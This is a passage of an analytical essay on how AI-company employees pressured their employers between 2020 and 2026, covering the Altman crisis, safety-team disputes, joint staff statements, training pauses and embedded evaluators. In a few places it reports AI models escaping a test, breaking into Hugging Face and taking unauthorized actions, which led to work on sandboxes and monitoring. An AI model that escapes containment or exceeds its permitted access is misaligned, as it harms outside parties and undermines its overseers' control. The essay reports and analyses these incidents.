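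Google also had much more to lose by refusing the Pentagon than it did in 2018, when it risked one contract for analysing drone footage. In 2026 it was selling a general-purpose model to the whole department. Anthropic had already refused similar terms, and the Pentagon had responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products and calling it a "supply chain risk", a label that Anthropic is challenging in court. Google could have feared the same treatment, and its share of the cloud contract was also at stake. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar agreements, so Google's refusal wouldn't have kept AI off the classified networks.

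Anthropic did refuse, however, so companies still had a choice despite the political pressure. Google's leaders had largely made theirs 14 months earlier, when they dropped the promise on weapons. The signatories of the April letter were therefore asking Google to reverse a policy it had already announced and defended, whereas its policy was still unsettled when the Maven protesters pressed it.

There are too few cases to measure how much each cause contributed. What Google stood to lose by refusing and its leaders' own aims seem to explain more than the labour market does, because DeepMind's researchers were still hard to replace and Google signed anyway. But the researchers had not yet used much of their leverage. Signing a letter doesn't take research time away from Google, and the staff who could have slowed work on Gemini had apparently kept working on it.

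## OpenAI: staff pressure from 2020 to 2026

Unlike the researchers at Google, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to stop work in November 2023, and within days they won the return of the chief executive the board had dismissed. OpenAI's other disputes, most of them more directly about safety, involved fewer people and had mixed results.

### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the next year. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), he was one of the OpenAI staff who compiled memos about Altman's alleged deceptions before leaving to start their own companies.

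Accounts differ on why the group left. A common one is that they objected to OpenAI's commercial turn and its deal with Microsoft. Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason, and has said he would rather build a company around his own vision than argue with someone else's.

The effect of their exit on OpenAI is even harder to judge, and nobody knows what the group could have won by staying. Leaving may have done what Hirschman feared and removed senior people who would have objected to later decisions. It also gave OpenAI a competitor in Anthropic, and OpenAI reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 after hearing that Anthropic had its own chatbot. But unhappy OpenAI researchers have since had an obvious place to go, which makes their threats to leave more believable.

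### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit and answered to its mission, not to investors. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation when directors raised a concern (Fortune (2024)).

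Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had sent other board members about seventy pages of messages and notes. The documents alleged that Altman misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about internal safety protocols, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 investigation for The New Yorker. The directors were doing an oversight board's job, whether or not they judged Altman fairly.

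Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed that night, according to a timeline by Neuron Makers. On Saturday, investors led by Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed the board to reverse its decision. Talks stalled on Sunday over who would control the board, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive.

Then Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join a new research team at Microsoft. News of this appeared at 12.17 on Monday morning, California time, and news of the OpenAI staff's threat to quit followed at 6.49, according to the headlines listed with The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. So the staff already had somewhere to go when their threat became public.

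More than 730 employees eventually threatened to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman (Allwork.Space, 2023). OpenAI had about 770 staff, so this is consistent with the 95 per cent figure Brockman gives in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the crisis, and that Nadella had forced the board to act by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. The guarantee removed the main deterrent to leaving, the loss of income, and let colleagues move together and continue the same work. In the earlier model's terms, L was close to the value of the whole company, so the board had reason to give way even if p was quite small. The board also had little reason to think p was zero, because Brockman and the three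 researchers had already left.

Money probably helped too. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Equity normally discourages people from leaving, but Altman's dismissal had put this sale in doubt, so staff had less to lose by leaving and a lot to gain if he returned. Loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and the prospect of selling their shares all gave staff reasons to sign, and we can't tell from the signatures how much each contributed.

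It probably overstates their determination as well. Once 650 people had signed, anyone who hadn't was conspicuous. Even Sutskever signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. Some signatories might never have moved to Microsoft, but the board couldn't tell how many.

The directors could have let everyone leave. In their letter, staff claimed that the directors had told executives that the destruction of the company "would be consistent with the mission". But the researchers would have done similar AI work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority. If the directors cared only about safety, the move to Microsoft was probably a better reason to give way than the damage to OpenAI.

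Toner, Sutskever and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board, but the directors won two concessions. Altman did not immediately get his own seat back, and a law firm investigated the events. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

This is the clearest case of AI staff forcing a decision on their employer, and they used their power to reverse an act of oversight. They saw themselves as opposing these particular directors, not oversight in general. Their letter said the directors were "not capable of overseeing OpenAI", and the board's poor explanation of the dismissal made that easy to believe. But p × L > C applies equally to any demand, including one that makes AI more dangerous. If a board delayed a profitable model shortly before a share sale, staff could send it much the same letter.

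### A fifth of the compute

Four months before the crisis, in July 2023, OpenAI had announced its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. According to the earlier predictions, a company is less likely to keep a promise about resources like this one.

The wording allowed several readings. If the company had, say, 100 units of compute in 2023, the team might receive 20 units each year or a total of 20 units over the four years.

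| Year | Company's compute | Team's share at 20 units a year | Team's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Second | 200 | 10 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Third | 400 | 5 per cent | 1.25 per cent |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

A recruit who heard "20 per cent" might expect far more than the company would later say it owed. OpenAI could also have left most of the chips until the last year, and then nobody could have proved a breach before 2027.

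Fortune's sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team never got close to the promised share under any of these readings. Leike partly confirmed this when he left, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute".

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune (2024)). He had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, so he had tried persuasion before resigning. He has not publicly mentioned any threat to leave unless the chips arrived.

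OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Later that month, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member until September. The committee may have been a response to the criticism, but it didn't give safety researchers any computing chips.

More people left over the following months. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her resignation within days of Leike's and suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions among its teams. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who had taken over its alignment work, followed him there in August.

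Schulman denied that he was leaving in protest. He wrote that he was not leaving for "lack of support for alignment research" and that the company's leaders had been very committed to it, according to Capital Brief. He may have been polite about old friends, or he may have been right about the team he ran in the summer of 2024, since conditions could have improved after Leike's complaints. Brockman began a long leave at the same time and said that he needed a rest (Fortune (2024)).

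The superalignment team ended only six months after the November letter, when much of the staff was the same. More than 730 people had threatened to leave in support of Altman, but no comparable group did so to get the team its chips. One reason may be that most employees didn't know how many chips the team had. Another is that any chips the team received would have been taken from somebody else's research.

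### The exit agreements

The next dispute began over an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, and it soon affected the rest of the staff. The agreement barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose their vested equity, the shares or options they had already earned, which most people expect to keep when they leave. For many, this equity was worth more than everything else they owned.

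Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost his family about 85 per cent of its net worth.

The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May, days after Leike and Sutskever resigned. Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do.

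Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI had noticed the problem about a month before the story appeared. The company therefore had time to fix it quietly, but the public learned of it first. Google's lifetime ban on criticism followed the same pattern two years later.

Within about a week of Vox's first story, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. They still worried that OpenAI could stop them from selling their shares, since the company was private and they depended on sales it organised. In June, OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff alike in those sales.

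This was a substantial retreat, and the circumstances were unusually favorable to the staff. If Altman was right that OpenAI had never used the power, the company lost little by giving it up. Keeping it would have alarmed every employee who owned equity, including those with no interest in AI safety. Former employees could also confirm the change by reading a letter. It is less certain that people then felt free to speak, because a former employee waiting for the next share sale still has a reason not to criticize the company.

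### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which suggests they did not feel safe giving their names.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

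- The company won't forbid criticism of its handling of risk, or punish it by withholding money people have earned.
- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

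The first demand had largely been won at OpenAI in the previous two weeks. The last was the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed.

OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline. It later published its policy on raising concerns. Google declined to comment. Anthropic was not the letter's main target, but a few weeks later one of the company's founders said that some of its severance agreements had contained similar bans on criticism, and that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. None of the three companies publicly adopted all four principles.

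The signatories had not threatened anything, and most had already left, so the companies could adopt only the parts they found easy. The letter's second principle mattered again in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three people in a dispute partly about when staff could take a concern to an independent organisation. Staff still had no clear rule on this.

### Brockman's second $25 million

By 2026 some staff were also objecting to the political spending of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It supports candidates who favour light AI regulation. It said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

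They paid the first half. Brockman said he had donated in a personal capacity, but employees criticised the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The dispute was about politics and concerned safety only indirectly, through laws that might one day require safeguards.

In May 2026, at a tense meeting with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, staff pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports from leaked Slack messages that on 1 June Kwon showed employees a preview of a blog post on OpenAI's political views. The published post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten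 days later Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the distraction, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

The employees' leverage was the prospect of people leaving. They warned that the political spending was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talent to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), an Arabic summary of the same leak. This was a softer threat than in 2023 because nobody had to promise to resign. Managers only had to think that a few good researchers might be recruited by a rival.

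The headline claim that employees forced Brockman to back down may be a little strong, because he was already late with his second payment when staff confronted Lehane. Leading the Future had said in February that the payment would arrive in the first quarter, but it hadn't arrived by the end of March. Earlier complaints may have made him hesitate, or he may have had doubts of his own. He told The Wall Street Journal in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, which seems the safest reading.

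Staff may also have influenced which legislation OpenAI supported. Some complained about its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer, which reported these events, does not claim that the complaints caused the change.

This is one of the easiest of OpenAI's concessions to check, but staff can check only part of it. Federal records show large donations to super PACs, so staff would eventually see if Brockman paid the second $25 million. Influence is harder to see, and OpenAI's post didn't mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. The head of an affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any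 money. One technical researcher was pleased that he could now show the post to congressional staff, but he may not have known what it left out.

Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October it was still spending to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A group of OpenAI employees had said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, less than 1 per cent of what Brockman withheld. Persuading Brockman not to give was therefore much more effective than the employees giving their own money, although the super PAC still had plenty.

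### The three dismissals of October 2026

News that Brockman had backed out appeared on 30 September. On 1 October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers mentioned earlier.

Both sides agree on much of what happened. After the news site's 1 September story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's latest model, the company opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three, among others, and asked to see their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal, investigators found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

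OpenAI also had some reason to worry about protecting its secrets. Weeks earlier, a man had been arrested for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The two sides disagree about whether the researchers did anything that justified dismissal. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the news site and point out that the article hurt their own effort to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the source. OpenAI has not publicly produced evidence that any of them was.

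OpenAI gave each researcher a different explanation. Korbak says his was only verbal and was about how he communicated with METR. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he had written on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the logs. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

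Balesni says that he had permission to discuss his proposal on model design with Greenblatt, that he removed company secrets before sharing it, and that he kept his managers informed. Wang's case was mainly an internal matter. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department nearly a year earlier to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

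OpenAI answered the letter on 9 October, saying its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, but without them the remaining staff cannot be sure why the researchers were fired.

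In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two similar cases might suggest that OpenAI treats safety staff harshly. They might also have arisen because safety staff talk to outsiders more than most researchers do, and so have more chances to break the rules.

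It would help to know what happened to the others whom security questioned. If some of them had used disappearing messages in the same way and kept their jobs, the company would need more evidence for its account. The researchers' account would look weaker if the three had done something that nobody else did.

In the letter, the three asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors, as Altman had promised, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI publicly agreed with much of this, saying that it was finalising contracts with assessors and that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. About three weeks after the dismissals, it announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some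 of the findings. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, with the limits on access described earlier. The fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end outside assessment has so far not come true.

The effect on other staff may last longer. If former colleagues are as afraid to raise concerns as Korbak told the Journal, their thresholds for joining a protest have gone up, even if all of OpenAI's reasons were sound. Wang had helped to popularise the idea of "pacing" AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for it, so there were many people who might have objected. She urged employees to take a stand, but the news reports describe frightened colleagues and no walkout.

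### What separated the wins from the losses

| Episode | Staff involved | Threat | Could staff check the result? | Did management already agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | More than 730 of about 770 | Resignation, backed by Microsoft's job offer | Yes, at once | Executives yes, the board no | Altman back in five days |
| Compute promise, 2023 to 2024 | One team | None known before its leaders resigned | Only with access to the figures | In public, yes | Promise reportedly unmet, team disbanded |
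| Exit agreements, 2024 | A few former employees | Publicity | Yes, in writing | Altman said so once the story was out | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Thirteen, including two from DeepMind | None | In part | With the milder points | Partial changes |
| Brockman's donation, 2026 | Number not known | Warnings that talent would leave | The donation yes, influence no | Brockman had some doubts | No second $25 million |
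| Monitorability and outside auditors, 2026 | Three, with some support | None | Hardly, for a new design | In principle | OpenAI fired the three, then signed with auditors |

The number of people applying pressure doesn't fully explain the results. A handful of former employees got OpenAI to change its exit terms, which all its staff had an interest in. An explicit threat wasn't always necessary either, since the company gave way on the exit agreements and Brockman's donation without one.

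The results fit the prediction that companies keep promises that are easy to check. But the changes that staff could check also cost little. OpenAI gave up a power over equity that it said it had never used, and Brockman kept $25 million of his own money. The promise of a fifth of the compute was both expensive to keep and hard to verify, so these cases can't show whether cost or ease of checking mattered more.

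Management's sympathy made the largest difference in November 2023. The executives wanted Altman back, so employees who signed the letter ran little risk of angering their own managers and probably pleased them. If the same employees demanded a safeguard that Altman opposed, they would risk angering those managers. The 95 per cent who signed are therefore a poor guide to how many would sign a letter he opposed. No large group of OpenAI staff threatened to leave in any of these episodes over a safeguard that the company's leaders had refused.

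## Staff action across companies in 2026

A manager at OpenAI who tells staff that slowing down would let a rival overtake them is less convincing if the rival's staff also want to slow down. In 2026 employees of competing developers twice signed joint statements, and a resignation at Anthropic in September led staff at several companies to press their leaders at the same time.

### A shared letter and a dropped promise

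In February, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, nearly 1,000 Google employees joined OpenAI staff in a letter supporting those limits. The signatories wanted their own leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Like Google's later dispute over classified work, the letter was about what a customer might do with the models, not about people losing control of them.

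The letter made sense as bargaining. The Pentagon could buy from another developer, so Anthropic would be in a stronger position if Google and OpenAI also refused. But xAI was willing to sell, so a joint refusal would still have left the Pentagon with a supplier, though perhaps not the one it wanted. In the end, OpenAI and later Google signed their own agreements.

The signatories were also asking for solidarity between leaders who strongly disliked each other. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Sam Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and that he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to hold hands for a group photo at a summit. Their companies had still tested each other's models before release, so the feud didn't rule out all cooperation.

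Also in February, Anthropic weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February dropped this commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic said it changed its promise to pause development because pausing while "less careful actors plowed ahead" could make the world less safe, as quoted in FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. Anthropic had no comfortable lead over OpenAI, so fear of rivals is a believable explanation. FoxxeLabs also notes that the change followed negotiations with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon wanted to use finished models more freely, and a promise to pause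 development didn't prevent that.

The change made the policy less useful to staff. They could have treated further training without adequate safeguards as a red line under the old wording. Now they would also have to show that Anthropic had a significant lead, which a manager can nearly always dispute by pointing to a rival's latest release. The company now expects to pause mainly when it has such a lead, which is when pausing would harm it least.

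Any objections from Anthropic's staff seem to have stayed inside the company. This fits the earlier prediction that staff protest less about a change in wording than about a visible event, but many of them may have agreed with the argument. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February, about two weeks before the new policy took effect. He may have known a revision was coming, but he does not appear to have given it as a reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that it was one. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in a New York Times essay, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*. Neither departure is known to have won a concession.

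By the summer, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that even the companies with the best safety practices were retreating from earlier commitments, and it named Anthropic first among them. None of the nine companies it graded scored above a D+ for "existential safety".

### Pacing the Frontier

The second joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared in late July. Its signatories were worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors and people may no longer be able to keep up. They asked the US government to back work between countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research.

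The signatories wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" and currently lacks the tools to do so. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so their request was more modest than some headlines suggested.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the list that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and the remaining 18 at other companies. Anthropic staff made up 47 per cent of the signatories, although Google is a far larger company. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. The total later passed 1,300.

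Senior signatories included Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Several other signatories later fell out with their employers, including Jacob Coxon; Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired in October; and the two DeepMind researchers who resigned that autumn over military work.

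OpenAI and Anthropic responded favorably, Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI agreed that it might be necessary to pace development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily agree because the request was addressed to somebody else. If forty researchers demand a monitor, their managers have to pay for it or risk losing them, but if the same researchers ask Washington to support an international effort, their managers can endorse the request without changing anything at work. In the earlier model, C is close to zero and there is no threatened loss, L. A company's agreement to such a request is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a real restriction.

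A manager can also learn little from the signatures about who would go against the company's wishes. An employee who signs alongside the chief executive may be brave or may be agreeing with the boss. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in November 2023, when the executives wanted Altman back as much as they did.

Asking government to act can still be the right choice, because it could lead to rules that bind every company. A public list of 867 names also helps with the threshold problem, because a worried engineer at Meta can see which colleagues share the worry. Staff can also remind their executives later that they signed.

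John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, came closer to making a demand of employers. In a comment beside his signature, he wrote that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Staff could have turned this into a request with a deadline, for example that each company publish by October how outsiders could verify that it had stopped a training run.

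OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the statement. The company told reporters this while presenting a mathematical result, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The statement contained no promises, so OpenAI didn't break one by starting the training.

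### Why the companies paused in August

Both companies had held back some work earlier that month. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic's measures are better documented. It stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises.

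Anthropic paused some AI training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some product teams stopped building new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

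Nolan describes growing concern among researchers and the July statement, then writes that the pauses came "partly in response to this". That is the most direct published evidence that staff caused the pauses, and it is fairly weak. She doesn't describe a meeting where staff demanded a pause and managers agreed.

The attack on Hugging Face is a simpler explanation for the pauses. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the company, and Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own in July. The companies paused the kinds of work that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to keep a model away from the outside world. Staff who feared automated AI research would have wanted a broader pause that didn't end when the new monitors were ready.

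A company whose product has just broken into somebody else's computers also has good legal and commercial reasons to stop the tests, even if none of its staff complain.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast, according to nine people cited in a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. The employees' concern may have made the pauses longer or made it easier for a sympathetic executive to move 150 engineers. But the attack alarmed staff and managers at the same time, so the timing doesn't show that staff concern caused the pauses.

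Anthropic paused this work six months after dropping its promise to pause. It had argued that it had no immediate need to stop as long as its safeguards were followed, but then a frightening incident showed that some of them were not good enough. The incident led the company to pause even without the promise. Staff can't count on this happening again, since the next incident may come too late.

### Coxon leaves and others speak up

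Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, whereas such warnings had usually come from safety staff. He had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

He told The Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. But he said he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In the terms used earlier, he was describing a company under competitive pressure, not an insincere one. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US developers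 easier to reach, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

Coxon had given up his bargaining power by leaving, but he had an audience. His posts drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026).

Support from colleagues who stayed was more unusual. Evan Hubinger had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

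Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind then spoke publicly too. Inside Anthropic, employees were more relieved than shocked. "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote in a message quoted by The Irish Times. If that description was accurate, many of them had been waiting for someone else to go first, as in Granovetter's account of thresholds.

Some of these staff urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, according to six people who spoke to The New York Times. None of the six is reported to have described a threat to resign or strike. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies. He may have meant it, but a company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do can carry on as long as one of them refuses.

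The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was the most direct attempt that week to use staff leverage. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September. It began as a small informal project. It aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told people who were thinking of leaving to also ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

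This aim differs from that of the July signatories because it puts the obligation on the employer. Mishkin does not work at OpenAI, so she can organise in public more easily, without risking a job there. But she cannot withhold work from the company, so the coalition will need members who can. It is too new to have a track record, and nobody has credited it with winning a concession.

### Did staff win the promise of outside evaluators?

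On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published a long essay calling for slower progress. Most of his plan depended on other companies or on governments, but he immediately committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, with offices, badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

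| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose incidents, and more than 1,000 employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August | Both companies pause some training and testing |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 10 September | Mishkin announces the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff |
| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators, and Altman follows |
| 29 September | Both companies sign a White House accord that includes outside audits |
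| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has started work inside the company |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four assessors |

The order of events doesn't by itself show that Coxon deserves the credit. Anthropic had been working with METR for a year on reviews of its risk reports, and at the end of August, before he resigned, it had said METR would independently review its incidents. An executive who wanted to announce something quickly already had a half-finished plan to use.

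The incidents had also shown why the usual outside tests were inadequate. Evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that only people working inside the company could have caught such a problem. Apollo hoped to be hired for this work, and OpenAI later hired it, but its point about timing is still correct.

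Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, both called for investigations after Coxon's posts. The companies may have seen accepting evaluators voluntarily as a good way to avoid compulsory ones.

Companies also had share listings to consider. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. A company preparing to list would want to reassure investors and lawmakers without giving up revenue, and letting in a few evaluators does that at a much lower cost than stopping a training run.

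Some people in business thought even a slowdown would suit the companies. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, said that most business customers don't use the newest models, so developers could save billions on training and sell what they already had. She also thought a slowdown would invite rules that hurt cheaper Chinese and open models. Her argument might explain why executives talk about slowing down, but it doesn't explain very well why OpenAI started a larger model two weeks before agreeing with Amodei. The New York Times also treated the listings as a reason for the companies to keep going.

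In February, researchers left both companies with public warnings, and no promise of evaluators followed. After serious incidents in July, the companies responded with pauses and reviews but still didn't promise employee-like access. The promise came only after a resignation and an incident had happened close together, and colleagues who stayed had confirmed much of what Coxon said. This suggests that Coxon and those colleagues affected when Amodei made the promise, and perhaps how generous it was. Three cases can't prove this, especially since a share listing was approaching in the last one.

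The employees who went to their executives that week asked for a pause but got evaluators instead. Evaluators are not a substitute for a pause, and a company choosing between the two would probably pick evaluators because they don't delay its next model.

### What the evaluators have been given

The companies soon tried to limit what they had promised. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had supported "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work.

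Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports and only removed confidential information. The worry about secrets is reasonable, but a model's design can be both a trade secret and what an evaluator most needs to see.

Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, and a week later it announced the agreement with METR. Staff may have pressed for this privately. But the evaluators also had some leverage, because Anthropic had promised independent evaluation in front of the whole industry and would have been embarrassed if the best-known evaluator had turned it down. The day before the announcement, METR published the terms it wanted.

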